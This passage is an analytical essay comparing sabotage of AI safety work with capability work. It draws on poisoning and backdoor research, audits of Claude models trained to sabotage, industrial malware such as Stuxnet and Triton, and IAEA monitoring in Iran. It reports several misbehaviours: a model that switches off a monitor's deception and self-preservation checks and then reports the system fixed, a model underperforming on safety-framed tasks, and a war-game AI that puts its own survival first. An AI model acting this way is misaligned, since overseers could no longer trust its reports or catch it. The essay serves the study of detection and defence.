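Students marked down the leaders most, as contest theory predicts. Someone who had finished four more envelopes than the person counting got credit, on average, for only about three of the four. Students distorted quality ratings more than counts. Such ratings are easier to pass off as honest opinion, and students rated even equally productive rivals nearly 0.2 lower than the letter carrier did. Reporting that everyone else had produced nothing would have paid best, but students reported zero in only nine of about 280 counts.

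If this preference carries over to AI, saboteurs would rather interfere with judgements than with measurements. Safety evaluation involves a lot of judgement, for example about whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. However, the students had no way to damage the envelopes themselves, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred to attack the work or its assessment.

Carpenter and colleagues think output fell because students expected their rivals to cheat them. Only 60% of students in the last version expected an honest count, compared with almost 90% across the whole experiment, and the effect on output disappeared once the researchers controlled for this difference. But they asked students about their expectations at the end of each session, after the students had assessed each other. Some who had worked carelessly or cheated may have decided only then that everyone else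 was cheating too.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of whether people who expect sabotage become careless faster than they become unproductive. The averages don't obviously support the paper's description of the fall in output as mainly one of quality. Compared with the ordinary bonus version, students produced 17% fewer envelopes, while the letter carrier's quality rating fell by about 8%. Compared with plain pay per envelope, the falls were 10% and 7%. If quality stands in for safety work, the relative loss (the fall in quality divided by the fall in quantity) would be about 0.5 in the first comparison and 0.7 in the second. A rating and a count aren't in the same units, and addressing envelopes badly isn't dangerous. Still, these results show no sign that people who expect sabotage become careless first.

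The victims could not defend themselves in either experiment. An AI company that expected sabotage would probably check its data and restrict access to its systems before it reduced its effort, so the laboratory result may be better evidence of how discouraged employees behave than of how a whole company would react.

### Whether anyone notices the tampering

Navaie's point about proving absence suggests that safety work is more fragile than capability work, because a spoiled safety test can look like a good result, whereas spoiling a training run produces a noticeably worse model. Saboteurs have falsified test results before, using malware called fast16.

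*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) weakens the claim about training. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data, but the extra text did not make the attack less effective.

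Without the phrase, the models wrote normally, so a check of their general performance would have raised no suspicion. The team also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. That model obeyed such requests when the phrase was present and refused them otherwise, so it would have passed an ordinary test of refusals. Slowing a rival down means making its model worse, which somebody might notice, but a saboteur can plant a hidden fault without doing that.

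The work shows that a hidden fault can take very little material, but it does not show that a rival could plant one in a frontier model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, and they put the documents straight into the training data without having to get them past a company's filters. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the fault.

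It is also hard to say which kind of work such an attack damages. The capability team loses nothing that it measures, because the model arrives on time and scores well. The evaluators lose no chips or tests either, but the model now has a fault that they need to find and don't know about. Relative loss doesn't capture this harm, because it is a ratio of lost resources.

Anthropic has tested whether its own checks would catch a model that was sabotaging the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who does a similar job before Anthropic's real releases, then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

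Bowman judged all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The AI auditor did much worse without Bowman. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts of the other two contained plain evidence, including statements that they meant to sabotage Anthropic, but the auditor lost that evidence when it summarised those transcripts with all the others. Bowman found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts individually. If a company under attack dropped the human review to save time and kept only the automated scores, it would lose the most effective part of the audit.

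One of those transcripts shows how sabotage can look like good news. An engineer asked the model to repair a crashing system that monitored AI outputs for signs of danger. The model switched off the checks for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the system was fixed. Staff would have seen a monitor that no longer crashed and raised no alerts about either behavior.

These saboteurs didn't try to hide, and they also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. A rival's agent would presumably be more careful. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026) that human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest research, and that even the best AI auditors failed to pinpoint most of the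 sabotage.

### Faults that look like good news

These results fit the argument that safety work is fragile, but another explanation fits them at least as well. A fault in any kind of work may go undetected because it produces the result people expected.

Suppose saboteurs have tampered with one safety test in 100. Honest tests find no danger 90% of the time, and tampered ones never find any. After a clean result, the probability that someone tampered with the test is

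$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 1.1\%,$$

which is hardly more than the 1% that staff would have assumed beforehand. If the tampering caused false alarms instead, an alarm would raise the probability to about 9%. A saboteur who wants to block a rival's release by making its model fail the tests is therefore much easier to suspect than one who wants a dangerous model to pass.

If 1% of training runs are sabotaged, and all of those disappoint along with 10% of the other runs, a disappointing run has about a 9% chance of having been sabotaged. If half of the other runs disappoint, the chance drops to about 2%. Because training is so unpredictable, the lower figure may often be closer to the truth. Staff would see that the model was poor and blame their own ideas.

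Part of the argument still holds. A team with a disappointing model at least knows there is a problem, even if it never learns the cause, and won't present the model as a success, while a team with a falsely clean safety test doesn't know that anything is wrong. Outsiders would probably also take longer to catch faults in safety work. If someone inflated a model's coding scores, customers would find out within days, but nobody may discover that a model gives dangerous advice until someone asks for it with bad intentions. This reasoning is plausible, but it still needs experimental support.

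No public experiment seems to have planted matching faults in capability work and safety work to see where they lasted longer. Shenoy and colleagues used ten projects, all of them safety research. Souly and colleagues tampered only with training. Treutlein and colleagues measured whether an auditor could recognise a bad model, not whether the auditor could find the damage the model had done.

Shenoy and colleagues describe work by OpenAI that comes closest to a matched comparison. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed fewer coding tasks when they were presented as safety research than when otherwise matching tasks were presented differently. Much of the gap remained after testers excluded open refusals and cases where the model had said it intended to withhold help. Safety work therefore suffered more than other work without any rival's involvement, and this loss could easily be mistaken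 for a rival's sabotage. The work also shows that researchers can match tasks closely enough for such comparisons.

A fair experiment on tampering would need to include faults that make results look better and faults that make them look worse, in both safety and capabilities work. If researchers compared only false safety passes with failed training runs, they would probably find that the safety faults went undetected for longer. But they couldn't tell whether this was because the faults were in safety work or because they made the results look good.

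Independent teams could detect some kinds of tampering by rerunning a company's safety tests. If they used their own machines and their own copies of the software, damage confined to the company's test systems would make their results differ from the company's. They would be less likely to catch a poisoned model, because everyone would be testing the same weights, probably with similar questions.

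More teams also bring more false alarms. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of catching a fault and a 10% chance of raising an alarm over honest work. If three teams work independently, the chance that at least one catches the fault rises to about 66%, and the chance of a false alarm to about 27%. If they share the same tools and blind spots, the chance of catching the fault stays close to 30%. Real audits seem to fall in between. Shenoy and colleagues found that combining several audits caught more of the sabotage but still missed much of it.

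Other teams should also repeat the detection experiments. Anthropic tested its own method, using five models and an auditor who already did the job. An outside team could learn much more by testing the method on saboteurs that try to hide than Anthropic would by again catching saboteurs that don't.

Independent checks could also remove much of the difference in fragility between safety and capability work. If such checks are as rare as Navaie's small pilot suggests, some of safety work's fragility comes from how seldom anyone repeats it. A company could change that fairly cheaply, because rerunning a test costs much less than rerunning a training run.

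### War games about an AI race

In war games, people play the government and company leaders who would order sabotage or decide how to respond to it. Tournaments and audits leave these decision-makers out. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about an AI race, players represent states, mainly the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Another exercise follows AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems that improve themselves become superhuman by the end of 2027.

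Neither exercise seems to have published figures on how often players choose sabotage, which systems they attack or what happens to safety spending afterwards. Anyone who cites these games as evidence that sabotage makes players abandon safety is relying on impressions of individual sessions.

The rules would also make such a count hard to interpret. Adler, in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, describes an AI 2027 session with about a dozen players. One played the US President, another played the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the forecast's pace. Under that rule, the facilitator decides how much a sabotaged training run slows a project.

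A dice roll decided the AI's initial values, and in Adler's session it produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Alignment research is supposed to influence those values, but a player who doubled or abolished the safety budget beforehand would have faced the same roll. Because one person represented every safety team, nobody could observe whether monitoring held up better than evaluation, or whether managers moved engineers from one to the other.

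Short rounds probably distort the results as well. A player can announce a cyberattack in one sentence, but the game has little room for the weeks that real organisations spend rebuilding a set of tests or arguing over next quarter's chips. This could make sabotage look more common than it would be and its effects on safety budgets look less important. Players may also feel they ought to create a crisis because they gave up an afternoon to take part in one. They risk nothing by attacking, whereas the students in Harbring and Irlenbusch's game had to pay for it.

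The research organisation RAND has dealt with one of these problems by running the same scenario several times with different people. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise four runs in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. The attackers were rogue AI agents, not a rival project, so the exercise doesn't bear directly on sabotage between developers, but its format would suit that subject well.

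Four runs are very few, though. Even if officials would cut safety work after half of all attacks, there would be a one in 16 chance of seeing no cuts in four runs. A more useful exercise would run the same race many times, with sabotage in a random half of the sessions, and record what players spent on safety in every round. That would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the race among players, though a manager with a real release date and budget might choose differently.

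## Which parts past cyber sabotage has hit

Governments have been sabotaging each other's industrial and weapons projects with malware for about twenty years, and security researchers have analyzed some of it. The code is good evidence of what the attackers meant to hit, because they had to specify the target in it. It is weaker evidence of why they chose that target, and it often doesn't show what happened to the victim.

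Several of these attackers targeted protection systems, industrial equipment that acts only to prevent damage or injury. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, contrasts them with production systems, which a plant needs in order to run. Engineers usually call protection systems "safety systems" when a failure could also hurt people. Protection systems are the closest industrial equivalent of AI safety work, so it matters whether saboteurs have singled them out.

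| Attack | Suspected author | Component attacked | Likely aim | Known effect | Firmness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, 2005 | The US, Israel or an ally | Software that simulates explosions | Delay a nuclear weapons programme, probably Iran's | None confirmed | Firm on the software, weaker on the author and victim |
| Stuxnet's pressure attack, by 2007 | The US and Israel | Cascade Protection System at Natanz, Iran | Wear out centrifuges early | Unclear | Firm on the target, weak on the effect |
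| Stuxnet's speed attack, 2009 | The US and Israel | Centrifuge drives at Natanz | Wear out centrifuges early | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges lost | Firm on the target, fair on the effect |
| Industroyer, 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Circuit breakers and protective relays in Ukraine | A blackout, then probably physical damage | A blackout of about an hour | Firm on the blackout, weaker on the wider aim |
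| Triton, 2017 | A Russian government research institute | Safety controllers at a Saudi refinery | Probably to make physical damage possible | The plant shut down safely | Firm on the target, fairly firm on the author, weaker on the aim |

### Why protection systems attract attackers

A plant with a failed protection system runs normally until a fault occurs, so staff may not notice the failure before the next inspection. A fault before then can destroy equipment when it should have caused only a brief shutdown.

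This makes protection systems tempting targets, but disabling one is a slow way to cause damage. Suppose a plant has a dangerous fault once every ten years on average, and its protection system fails to contain one fault in 100. The plant then has an accident about once every 1,000 years. Disabling the protection system makes accidents 100 times as frequent, but that is still only one every ten years. If staff test the system every six months, the attacker has about a 5% chance of causing an accident before they discover it is disabled.

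An attacker in a hurry therefore has to cause the fault as well, or wait for a moment when the victim is likely to cause it. The same would be true of an AI project. Spoiling a company's test for dangerous behaviour does no harm until the company builds a dangerous model, and a rival that wants results this year can't count on that happening in time.

### Two attacks on the same centrifuges

Stuxnet was malware built to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. Its older known version targeted the Cascade Protection System, raising the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the operators' screens replayed a short recording of normal readings. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, traces this version to November 2007, when someone submitted a copy to a malware-scanning service, and dates its control servers to 2005.

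Langner thinks the attackers wanted the centrifuge rotors to break early, but not necessarily during the attack. The code monitored the pressure and stopped before it caused a catastrophe. Wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have been easier, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly quickly.

The attackers who took over the protection system for Iran's centrifuges were hitting production too. Centrifuges broke so often that the system was constantly cutting off the broken ones and releasing excess pressure so that the rest could keep running. Langner judges that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without it.

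Some AI safety work has the same double role. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of making it fit to sell, and a company may be unable to release a model without classifiers that catch misuse. A saboteur might attack either one just to delay the product.

Nobody outside Iran seems to know how well the pressure attack worked. In 2009 the attackers switched to manipulating the centrifuges' speed, sometimes running them too fast and sometimes slowing them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. McDonald and colleagues take the change as a sign that the earlier version had not fully met its goals. Langner suggests other possible reasons, including that somebody wanted to try something new.

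The speed attack hit production equipment and left the protection system working, so it could still isolate centrifuges as they broke. The attackers had already written code to disable the protection system, and the new version included that code but didn't run it. Langner reads this restraint as further evidence that they didn't want a catastrophe.

Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, puts Iran's losses to Stuxnet at a thousand centrifuges. Langner is more cautious, because the troubles that international inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had other causes. He still estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every working machine might not have delayed the programme any longer. Slow, puzzling losses also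 helped the attackers by making the engineers doubt their own competence.

### Relays in Ukraine, safety controllers in Saudi Arabia

In December 2016, malware called Industroyer or CrashOverride blacked out about a fifth of Kyiv. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024), the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Operators restored the power in about an hour, which seemed a small effect for such elaborate software.

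Dragos, an industrial security firm, later offered an explanation. After cutting the power, the attackers disabled the station's computers and then tried to disable four protective relays, devices that disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. Engineers hurrying to restore power by hand would have had no working relays and no view of the station's digital systems. They might have overloaded a transformer or a power line, which could have taken weeks or months to repair. The attackers would not have had to wait years for a fault, because the engineers' attempt to restore power would itself have strained the equipment.

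The attempt on the relays failed. Greenberg reports that the attackers' commands went to the wrong addresses, probably because of a configuration mistake, while SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* attributes the failure to errors in the tool's code. Backup relays might have prevented the damage anyway. Dragos inferred the destructive aim from the order of the attackers' steps, and nobody has confirmed it. The inference is fairly good, though, because attacking relays after the power is off has little point unless the attacker is thinking about what happens when it comes back on.

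Triton is the clearest case of an attack on safety equipment. In August 2017 attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers that stop the process at a Saudi petrochemical refinery when conditions become dangerous. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that the malware could have let dangerous conditions continue, risking severe damage or deaths. The US Treasury blamed a Russian government research institute in 2020, and US prosecutors later charged one of the institute's programmers. The attackers' final aim is less certain, because investigators have had to infer it from what the malware could do.

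The altered code failed one of the safety system's internal checks, and the system shut the process down. The refinery lost production while investigators looked for the cause. The attack on safety equipment therefore reduced output, because the designers had built the equipment to stop the plant when it could not verify its own code.

An AI company could adopt the same rule by stopping its AI agents whenever the software monitoring them stops, and delaying a release whenever evaluators can't trust their results. Sabotage of safety work would then mainly set back capability work. Anthropic disclosed a case of the opposite default, in which people could keep using models that were missing biological safeguards. The default may affect how much safety work is lost relative to capability work as much as the saboteur's choice of target does.

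Poor defences also helped the attackers in Saudi Arabia. The refinery had not properly separated its safety network from its other networks, and it had left the safety controllers open to reprogramming. This partly supports the idea that safety systems suffer because their owners guard them badly. But the safety systems were not the easiest target to reach. The attackers had been inside the company's office network, where they could have done plenty of damage, for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers.

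The specialists who supported the victim's safety system did not at first recognise the failures as a cybersecurity problem, and the company called in security experts only after they recurred.

Attacks on protection systems also look less effective than their reputation suggests. Of the three attempts described so far, two failed and the result of the other is unknown. When UC Santa Cruz researchers ran Industroyer against several types of equipment, it worked on some but failed on others because of bugs. Langner points out that a small change to the Natanz plant could have made the pressure attack useless, and Iran did make such changes over the years.

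Two cases count against the idea that experience teaches saboteurs to prefer safety systems, though they could easily be a coincidence. A simpler version of Industroyer appeared in Ukraine in 2022, and the UC Santa Cruz team thinks it was meant for circuit breakers in particular substations. Stuxnet's developers had earlier moved from attacking protection equipment to attacking production equipment.

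### Falsified tests

The closest precedent for tampering with AI evaluations is malware from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations while they ran. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) disclosed it in April 2026. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that it affected two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It interfered only when someone was simulating the kind of detonation that sets off a nuclear weapon.

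Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* names Iran as the likely target and the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely author. Part of the evidence is a leaked US National Security Agency file with instructions for the agency's hackers to carry on if they found fast16 on someone's computer. The file also suggests that fast16 was used, but no victim has come forward.

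The malware copied itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelLABS thinks this was meant to stop engineers from catching the errors by repeating a calculation on a second machine, which would give the same wrong answer. The attackers also built the malware to stay inside that network, so a colleague at another site would probably have got the right answer. An AI company that reruns a suspicious evaluation on another part of the same cluster would be relying on a check that this kind of malware could defeat.

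It is less clear whether the false results made designs look worse or better than they were. According to Zero Day, they made sound designs look like failures so that engineers would waste months fixing problems that didn't exist. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, told Zero Day that faulty calculations were very unlikely to have ended up in a real device. Before Symantec identified the nuclear target, Reversemode guessed in *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* that the results would instead have made engineers think a material was stronger than it was. Symantec considers both possible but expects delay in either case.

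The engineers may have noticed that something was wrong. The malware had separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added code for an older version after code for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers went back to the older version when they saw odd results, and that the attackers then added code for it. If so, the engineers blamed the software rather than an enemy, which fits the earlier argument that people attribute disappointing results to ordinary causes. The evidence for this is weak, however, because it rests on the order in which the attackers seem to have added the code.

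These simulations tested whether a weapon would work, not whether it was safe. The equivalent in an AI project is the small experiments researchers use to decide whether a new training method deserves a large run. A saboteur who followed fast16 closely would make good methods look useless, which would set back capability work. So even proof that a rival had tampered with a company's evaluations would not show that the rival had attacked the company's safety work.

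False reassurance also has a precedent. Stuxnet showed operators normal readings to hide the damage it was doing to the centrifuges. The AI counterpart is the saboteur discussed earlier, who tampers with tests to hide a planted fault.

In some ways, falsifying an AI evaluation would be easier than what fast16's developers did. They needed expert knowledge of nuclear physics and apparently kept track of which software their targets used, whereas much AI evaluation software is public. Physical quantities also have to agree with one another, and Symantec notes that changing a single output would have left inconsistencies an expert might spot. AI test scores depend less on one another, since a model can plausibly be good at biology and poor at chemistry. The best check is probably to read the transcripts behind the scores, as Bowman did in Anthropic's audit.

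### How often industrial malware has touched protection systems

In early 2025, Lyons of The Register counted nine known families of malware made specifically for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and power grids. ASIS International's *No Longer a PIPEDREAM* described Pipedream as the seventh in 2022, and FrostyGoop and Fuxnet followed in 2024. The other six are Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy2, Industroyer, Triton and Industroyer2.

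The main count below includes a malware family if any known version contained code for altering or disabling a protection system, whether or not the code worked. Three of the nine families meet this rule (Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton). Other reasonable rules give different counts.

| Counting rule | Families that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any version had code for attacking a protection system | Stuxnet, Industroyer, Triton | 3 of 9 |
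| Every known version was mainly for attacking protection systems | Triton | 1 of 9 |
| Any version attacked protection systems or remote monitoring sensors | Stuxnet, Industroyer, Triton, Fuxnet | 4 of 9 |

Fuxnet belongs in the last row because it jammed communications with sensors on gas, water and sewage networks. Monitoring counts as safety work in an AI project, so that row may be the fairest comparison. Pipedream is hard to classify because it works on a wide range of controllers, some of which might do protective jobs. Counting it would add one to the first and last rows. The community list *awesome ics malware* also includes BlackEnergy3 and Irongate, and adding them would reduce the main result to 3 of 11.

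A third is a high share for equipment that is idle most of the time, but nine families are too few to draw much of a conclusion from. If they were a random sample of industrial malware, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%. They also came from a handful of decision-makers. Zero Day treats fast16 and Stuxnet as parts of one campaign against Iran, and the GRU was responsible for both versions of Industroyer.

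The attackers' purpose seems to matter more than the overall share. In 2019, Greenberg knew of only three pieces of malware meant to destroy physical equipment: Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton. All three targeted protection systems. Neither of the other two families known at the time is known to have touched protection systems; Havex gathered information, and BlackEnergy2 targeted operators' screens. The match between destructive aims and protection systems is partly circular, though, because analysts inferred Industroyer's destructive purpose largely from its attempted attack on the relays.

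### Attacks the count leaves out

Lyons notes that attackers can usually disrupt a plant with ordinary tools, without special industrial malware. The term's definition is also unsettled. Dragos' *Understanding ICS Malware* (2025) describes uncertainty over whether EKANS, a ransomware program that could shut down industrial software, counts as industrial malware.

Two of the most destructive attacks on companies hit ordinary computers. In 2012 Shamoon, which US officials blamed on Iran, erased tens of thousands of machines at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In 2017 NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine and crippled shipping, drug and food companies around the world. Neither attack depended on finding a safety system. If rival AI projects behaved like these attackers, they would resemble the saboteurs with poor aim in the earlier example, and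 losses would depend on exposure.

The first Ukrainian blackout, in December 2015, also suggests simpler attacks work better. Attackers broke into three electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The outages lasted up to six hours, compared with about one hour in the more sophisticated attack a year later.

But those attackers also attacked the victims' ability to respond. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) classifies at least eight of their techniques as hindering the response, including blocking commands and reports and destroying data. A saboteur who wanted to ruin a training run might similarly wipe logs and silence alerts to slow the recovery. Such an attack would badly damage monitoring, even though the real target was training.

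Adding Shamoon, NotPetya and the 2015 blackout to the nine families would lower the share that touched protection systems to 3 of 12. Many lesser-known attacks have hit office systems, so the share among all destructive cyberattacks must be far lower.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because quiet attacks are the hardest to find. Nobody publicly explained fast16 for more than 20 years, and almost no antivirus product recognised its main file when SentinelLABS wrote about it. Langner thinks the pressure version of Stuxnet might never have been discovered if the attackers hadn't followed it with a noisier one. Investigators found Triton because it tripped a shutdown. If it had worked, the refinery would have kept running normally without its protection, and a later explosion might have passed for an accident. The known attempts on protection systems may look so clumsy partly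 because clumsy attempts are more likely to be discovered.

### Damage and delay

How much of this applies to AI depends mostly on what the saboteur wants. The attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia seem to have wanted to cause physical destruction, or at least to be able to, and disabling protection helps with that. The campaign against Iran is closer to rivalry over AI, because the attackers were trying to hold back a technology they feared. They falsified tests of whether a weapon would work, took over a protection system that Iran needed for production, and finally attacked the production equipment directly. They don't seem to have been trying to leave Iran with a working but unsafe programme.

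One campaign can't show what every state would do, and it is even weaker evidence about companies. All the suspected attackers here were governments or worked for them, whereas in theory a commercial competitor had the strongest reason to attack a rival's release tests.

Industrial damage also tends to stay where it happens. A transformer fire north of Kyiv would not have endangered the people in Russia who caused it. But ruining a rival's safety tests could let an AI escape and harm the saboteur's own country, so a government that feared this should be more reluctant than these attackers were.

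## How monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme fared after sabotage

Iran's response to suspected sabotage since 2020 is unusually well documented, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported every few months on how much uranium Iran was enriching and how much IAEA inspectors could see. These reports show how a victim behaved over several years, which the code of an attack reveals little about. In the comparison with AI, enrichment clearly corresponds to capability work, while the inspectors are closer to outside evaluators than to an AI company's own safety staff.

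The comparison is loose even for outside evaluators. Iran accepted inspectors under treaties, and accepted extra inspections in the 2015 nuclear deal in return for sanctions relief, but it didn't need their findings. An AI developer needs to know whether its models are fit to sell, so it has more reason to protect its testing than Iran had to protect inspections. But the IAEA has legal rights of access that most outside evaluators lack, which should make evaluators easier to shut out. The attacks on Iran were also hard to miss, since they included explosions and a killing, whereas sabotaged training can be mistaken for bad luck.

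### From the Natanz explosion to the loss of access

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz |
| 27 November 2020 | Assassins kill the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
| 2 December 2020 | A law orders more enrichment and threatens to end extra inspections |
| 4 January 2021 | Iran starts enriching uranium to 20% |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran ends the extra inspections |
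| 11 April 2021 | An explosion damages the main enrichment plant at Natanz |
| 17 April 2021 | Iran starts enriching uranium to 60% |
| 23 June 2021 | An attack damages a centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj |
| December 2021 | Iran agrees to new cameras at Karaj |
| June 2025 | Israel and the US openly bomb nuclear sites, and Iran suspends cooperation with the IAEA |
| February 2026 | A second round of open strikes begins |
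| November 2026 | Inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites |

*Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020) reported that, within days of the July explosion, a member of Iran's parliament blamed it on "infiltration" and "espionage" by IAEA inspectors. Rouhi saw growing circumstantial evidence that Israel and the United States were responsible, and predicted that sabotage would help the Iranian politicians who wanted fewer inspections.

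The law that followed Fakhrizadeh's death gave those politicians much of what they wanted. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*, the law required Iran to end the extra inspections after 60 days unless sanctions on banking and oil were lifted. Iran still let inspectors into its enrichment plants after February 2021, though no longer every day on request. IAEA cameras elsewhere, such as in the workshops that made centrifuge parts, went on recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the footage.

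### Six months without cameras at Karaj

The workshop at Karaj made rotor tubes and bellows, two of the main parts of a centrifuge. According to Israel National News, officials told The New York Times that the workshop was on a list of targets Israel gave the Trump administration in early 2020. The attackers were therefore probably targeting the workshop, not the four IAEA cameras inside it.

Iran took all four cameras down after the attack. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that the agency asked to see them on 9 July, got no reply, and asked again in August. Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, ten weeks after the attack. One was in pieces, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras, but the recording unit and storage medium of the destroyed one were missing.

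Iran's atomic energy organisation later insisted that the sabotage had destroyed the missing records. IAEA head Rafael Grossi called their disappearance "very strange" (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*).

On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service their equipment and replace its storage media. According to the IAEA's update of 26 September, they did so everywhere except Karaj between 20 and 22 September. Iran refused them access to the Karaj workshop on 26 September and twice more in October. It maintained that the agreement didn't cover Karaj, and told the agency it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack.

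Grossi flatly rejected that idea. The IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2021) explains that the cameras are a commercial model, which the agency checks on delivery and then keeps under its own watch. The two sides settled the dispute on 15 December. According to the IAEA, they agreed that Iranian security officials could examine a sample camera with inspectors present, and that the agency would install new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. Masterson cites a report that it did so.

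*Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Masterson and Davenport, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that production restarted in August and had yielded parts for about 170 centrifuges by mid-November. If that is right, the workshop resumed production before it had cameras again. The attack would have stopped production for five to ten weeks, while the workshop had no cameras for six months, roughly three to five times as long.

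That ratio is crude, because a restarted workshop may run well below its normal rate, and this one reportedly sped up only in November. It also ignores that Iran could make up for lost production by working longer hours, whereas nobody can recover footage that was never recorded in autumn 2021. An AI developer would have the same problem if it lost the logs of what its AI agents had done.

### Damage, distrust and bargaining

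The attack caused little of the loss of monitoring at Karaj. It damaged at most two of the four cameras, and the only evidence for that is Iran's account, because inspectors first saw the cameras after Iran had removed them. IAEA staff were ready to install replacements in September, and if Iran had let them in, the cameras would have been back about three months earlier.

After the April explosion at Natanz, Iran similarly kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium, citing safety and security. By November, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on another way to check the machines, so the restriction inconvenienced the agency more than it reduced what the agency knew.

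Distrust harmed monitoring more than the physical damage did. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that inspectors had faced "excessively invasive physical searches" under new security procedures since April 2021, and that the searches left them feeling intimidated. The agency doesn't link the searches to the Natanz attack, but they began in the same month.

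It is hard to tell how much of the distrust was sincere. Iran let inspectors service the agency's cameras at every other site in September, which is odd if its officials believed that saboteurs could exploit them. The open criminal investigation at Karaj may explain part of the difference. Iran may also have wanted to hide what the workshop was making, although The Wall Street Journal's report mentioned no evidence of diverted centrifuges.

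Bargaining explains the timing better. Iran had already said it would hand over the stored footage only when the nuclear deal was restored, so the footage was something it could trade. During the dispute, its envoy wrote that its decisions on monitoring equipment rested on "political rather than legal considerations", as EA WorldView (2021) reported. The United States had threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's board if Iran didn't give way by the end of the year, and Iran did so with two weeks to spare. A security investigation may have finished then by chance, but the deadline is a simpler explanation.

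Bargaining is the motive that applies least well to AI, since a company faces no sanctions that it could get lifted by offering evaluators access. A government might bargain this way if an international agreement on AI ever required inspections. Distrust applies much better, because outside evaluators bring their own people and software into a developer's systems and are natural suspects after a break-in, even if they had nothing to do with it. As with the sample camera, a simple precaution is to let the developer's security staff examine the evaluators' tools, but before an attack happens.

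### Whether sabotage slowed the programme

| Attack | Estimates of the delay | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Three to five years at first, later two years or almost nothing | Disputed |
| Natanz workshop, July 2020 | Several months (Iran), one to two years (outside experts) | No clear measure |
| Natanz enrichment plant, April 2021 | Nine months (Israel), very little (Iran) | Nearly all cascades in use by late August |
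| Karaj workshop, June 2021 | None, since Iran first said it had foiled the attack | Production reportedly restarted in August |

Estimates of the damage tended to shrink over time. Rouhi notes that analysts first thought Stuxnet had set Iran back three to five years, and that later studies found it might have had no significant effect. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, argues that the malware disrupted enrichment only briefly. Langner's estimate of two years lies between the extremes. Part of the disagreement is about what Iran would have achieved without Stuxnet, which nobody can observe.

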